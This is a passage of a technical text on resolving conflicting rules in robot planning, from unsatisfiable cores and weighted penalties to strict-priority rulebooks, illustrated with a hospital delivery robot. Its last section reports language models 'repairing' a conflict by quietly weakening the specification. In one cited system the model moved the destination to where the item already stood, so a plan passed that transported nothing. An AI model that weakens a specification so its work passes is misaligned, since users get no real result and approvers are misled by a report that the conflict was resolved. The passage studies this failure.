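After five calls to the planner, only the isolation and delivery rules are left. If the planner times out during one of these calls, the program should restore the rule it removed for that call. The final set may then be larger than necessary, but its rules still conflict. If the program treated the timeout as "no plan", it could discard a rule that the conflict depends on and leave a set of compatible rules.

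The core that the program finds also depends on the order in which it removes rules. As the first section showed, nobody can take medicine from the tray without coming within a metre of the robot, so the delivery rule also conflicts with the distance rule. If the program removes the isolation rule first, there is still no plan, and the core it finds consists of the delivery and distance rules. *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas* (2024) notes that a single formula can have exponentially many cores, although finding one takes only polynomial memory.

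*Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* (Roveri, Di Ciccio and colleagues, 2022) presents four algorithms for finding a core, which complement one another on standard benchmarks. These algorithms work only on formulas, so to find a conflict that depends on the building, the engineer can write the domain description as a formula too and tell the program never to remove it.

### Refusing, or changing a rule

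The simplest response is to refuse the task and ask the staff. The robot stays at the dock and reports the two conflicting rules, and the staff send a nurse. This takes one extra proof that no plan exists and one extra planner call per rule. Refusing works well if waiting is safe and somebody answers.

A self-driving car about to hit an obstacle can't wait for an answer, so the specifications in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) have "no concept of infeasibility". The car has to choose the least terrible outcome, even if every outcome is terrible.

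Another option is to revise the specification as little as possible, a problem that *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (2014) studies for specifications written as automata. If a revision can only drop whole rules, a program can try every subset. Five rules have 32 subsets, but twenty have more than a million, and each subset may need its own planner call.

The smallest revision can also be a bad one. The delivery rule is in both of the hospital's conflicts, so dropping it alone resolves both. Keeping it would require dropping the isolation rule and the distance rule. A program that minimises the number of dropped rules would therefore drop the delivery rule and leave the patient without medicine.

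Measuring changes in metres or minutes does not solve this problem. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation* (2026) describes a drone system in which a language model chooses whether to relax a condition or its timing, and an optimiser then calculates the smallest sufficient change. In the hospital example, extra time wouldn't help because the robot cannot reach the bed from outside the room. The optimiser would have to let it go a few metres inside. Although that distance is small, the robot may be contaminated as soon as it crosses the threshold.

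### Putting a price on violations

PDDL3 lets an engineer turn a constraint into a *preference*, which a plan may violate at a price. The isolation rule becomes

`(preference iso (always (not (isolation))))`,

and the engineer adds a term such as `(* 20 (is-violated iso))` to the cost that the planner minimises. If every action has one outcome, deciding whether a plan exists below a given cost is still in PSPACE, because the solver only has to remember a running total as well. In practice, finding the cheapest plan can take much longer than finding any plan, because the solver must rule out everything cheaper.

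For a constraint like this one, `is-violated` is either 0 or 1, so once the robot has entered the room, staying all afternoon adds nothing to the penalty. Censi and colleagues recommend measuring how badly a plan violates each rule. For a speed limit, they suggest measuring the time spent above it, and for a collision with a person, the energy transferred to the person's body.

*Minimum-violation planning* looks for the plan that violates the rules least overall. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) give each LTL formula a reward and search for the trace whose satisfied formulas have the largest total reward. To avoid running up to 2^n searches, one for each subset of n formulas, they build one automaton that tracks all the formulas and their rewards, and search its product with the robot's state graph once. The search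 takes slightly more than linear time in the size of the product, but the product can be exponential in the combined length of the formulas.

Adding up penalties means that enough of one benefit can pay for any violation. Suppose the isolation room does have a hatch, but the robot has to wait 40 minutes for a nurse to open it from inside. No plan satisfies both rules, since the robot must either enter the room or be 30 minutes late:

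| Plan | Enters the isolation room | Minutes late | Cost at 20 per entry and 1 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| go in | yes | 0 | 20 |
| wait at the hatch | no | 30 | 30 |

Under the weighted sum, the robot enters the room. On a quieter day, when the nurse comes after 25 minutes, the penalty for waiting is only 15 and the robot stays outside. Whether it enters a room full of infectious patients therefore depends on how busy the nurses are. If the isolation rule has strict priority over the delivery rule, the robot waits at the hatch on both days.

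Large enough weights can have the same effect as strict priority. If a delivery can be at most 480 minutes late, a penalty of 481 for entering the room outweighs any delay. For rules that a plan either satisfies or violates, Tůmová and colleagues point out that rewards of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 put five rules in strict order, since each reward is larger than the sum of those after it. But somebody has to choose the weights, which Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) describe as highly dependent on the situation and easy to misinterpret in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*.

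### Strict priorities and rulebooks

Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy developed *rulebooks* for the company's self-driving cars. A rulebook consists of a set of rules, each with a measure of violation, and a ranking of the rules, which may be incomplete. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying behind a double line, the car should cross the line to avoid an obstacle.

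Designers can leave two rules unranked if they don't care which one the planner breaks. They can later add rankings, merge rules of equal rank or add new rules at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a strict preference the rulebook already had between two outcomes. A ward could therefore add its own rules below the hospital's without weakening infection control.

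The ranking itself can be questionable. In one example, the car can either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause, so the car hits the object. With strict priority, it would hit the object even if that collision were far more violent. *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2019) contains a less visible ranking. When an adversary can prevent the robot from satisfying its specification, the method maximises the probability of completing the task and only then minimises violations of a rule such as "avoid obstacles". In the hospital, the method would put delivery above isolation.

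Strict priority can also be too sensitive. If keeping a metre from people ranks above punctuality, the robot should arrive an hour late to avoid coming one millimetre closer to a nurse. Halder and colleagues avoid this by sorting violations into levels and treating all violations at the same level as equal. In their example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision comes first, then making progress, then staying in lane. They multiply the three violation levels by 32, 4 and 1 and add them up:

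| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overtake and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| stay in lane and make little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The highest levels for progress and lane are 6 and 3, so a path without a collision scores at most 27, and no gain in progress can make up for a collision.

The levels also make planning faster. The usual way to enforce strict priority is to optimise one rule at a time, keeping the results for all higher rules fixed. With twelve rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, this took 4.9 seconds on average and found no solution in 51.3 per cent of scenarios. Using a single score took 0.38 seconds. Both methods used the same solver, which tries random paths and cannot guarantee finding the best one. The solver probably accounts for part of the usual method's failure rate, because it has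 to discard every random path that doesn't match the results for higher rules.

Coarse levels allow some of the trade-offs that strict priority is meant to prevent. If the hospital put all distances from 50 to 90 centimetres at the same level, the robot could move 40 centimetres closer to a nurse to save a minute.

### Is a rule that can give way still a safety rule?

Softening a safety rule can defeat its purpose when the planner combines rules in a weighted sum, because the robot may break a rule that it could have kept. With strict priority, the robot breaks the top rule only if every available plan would break it. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) argues that designers generally can't guarantee every rule under all conditions, so they need a way to justify violations formally.

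A conflict also often shows that the formula was stronger than the rule the staff had in mind. They may only have wanted to stop the robot from carrying an infection to other patients. In that case, the isolation rule should be

`G (isolation → (¬ward W disinfected))`,

where `ward` is true when the robot is in an ordinary ward. The robot may now deliver the medicine, but it has to be disinfected before it visits an ordinary ward. As with picking up waste, the domain description must make `disinfected` false when the robot enters the isolation room.

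According to Halder and colleagues, a car may have no compliant path because the rules are too restrictive, other drivers break them, or the planner's assumptions are wrong. Only the first is a reason to rewrite a rule. A bed blocking the hatch doesn't make the isolation rule too strict. The staff may also have intended the rule exactly as they stated it, for example because the robot's fan could spread an airborne disease.

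An engineer could keep every rule hard and write an exception for each conflict, but Halder and colleagues consider this cumbersome and often intractable. With twelve rules, there are 4,083 combinations of two or more that might conflict. *What to Do When You Can't Do It All* (2020) allows hard and soft specifications in the same problem, so a hospital could keep the isolation rule hard and soften only the deadline.

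As another safeguard, a planner can seek approval before it breaks a rule. In Halder and colleagues' design, the car first looks for a path that follows the rules, and a safety operator or an automated check should approve any deliberate violation. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. The hospital's planner should also report every violation. Otherwise it will keep returning plans, and the staff may never learn that their rules conflict.

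### Letting a language model repair the conflict

Several recent systems send the solver's diagnosis to a language model and ask it to repair the specification. This is risky because almost any weakening of the rules can produce a plan. Given the core of isolation and delivery, a model could delete the isolation rule or change the destination from the bed to the corridor outside, and the planner would accept either change.

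*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) tries to prevent such repairs through the wording of the prompt. The prompt lists the constraints in the core and asks the model to correct or remove any that misstate the original problem. If all of them are faithful, the model should leave them unchanged so that the system can report that no solution exists. The system allows up to three rounds of repair. This design makes "no plan" an acceptable answer, but the model still has to judge which constraints are faithful, and the core contains no information about that.

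A core also doesn't show which rule the staff would rather relax. *AWARE-US* (2026) makes this point about requests to recommendation systems, and its method ranks the user's constraints by importance and relaxes the least important first. For a hospital, the staff should provide that ranking, since a language model could easily guess that a waiting patient matters more than an isolation rule whose purpose nobody has explained.

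*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) reports a repair that lost the intended meaning. The user wanted an item transported, but the conveyor couldn't reach the requested station. In two of five runs, the model changed the destination to the station where the item already was. This removed the conflict, so the planner returned a valid plan with no transport. The system gave fully satisfactory diagnoses in the other three unsolvable cases. A scenario with more than one conflict needed two rounds of repair, because the second conflict appeared only after the first repair, as the distance conflict would in the hospital.

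Jiang and colleagues, whose NL-PDDL-Bench was discussed earlier, ran a larger test. They compared each repaired problem's plan with the plan for the correct version. For GPT-OSS 20B, feedback from the planner raised the share of solvable problems from 30 to 38 per cent after training. The share with matching plans rose by the same amount, so most of these repairs seem to have kept the meaning. But every problem in the test had a solution, so the experiment can't show whether the model would leave a genuine conflict in place.

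The conveyor system asks a person to approve each change before it takes effect. An approver who sees only "conflict resolved" and a valid plan could easily miss that the item never moves. In the hospital, the approver should also see what the repaired plan does for the patient, along with one example of a plan that the old rules prohibited and the new ones allow.
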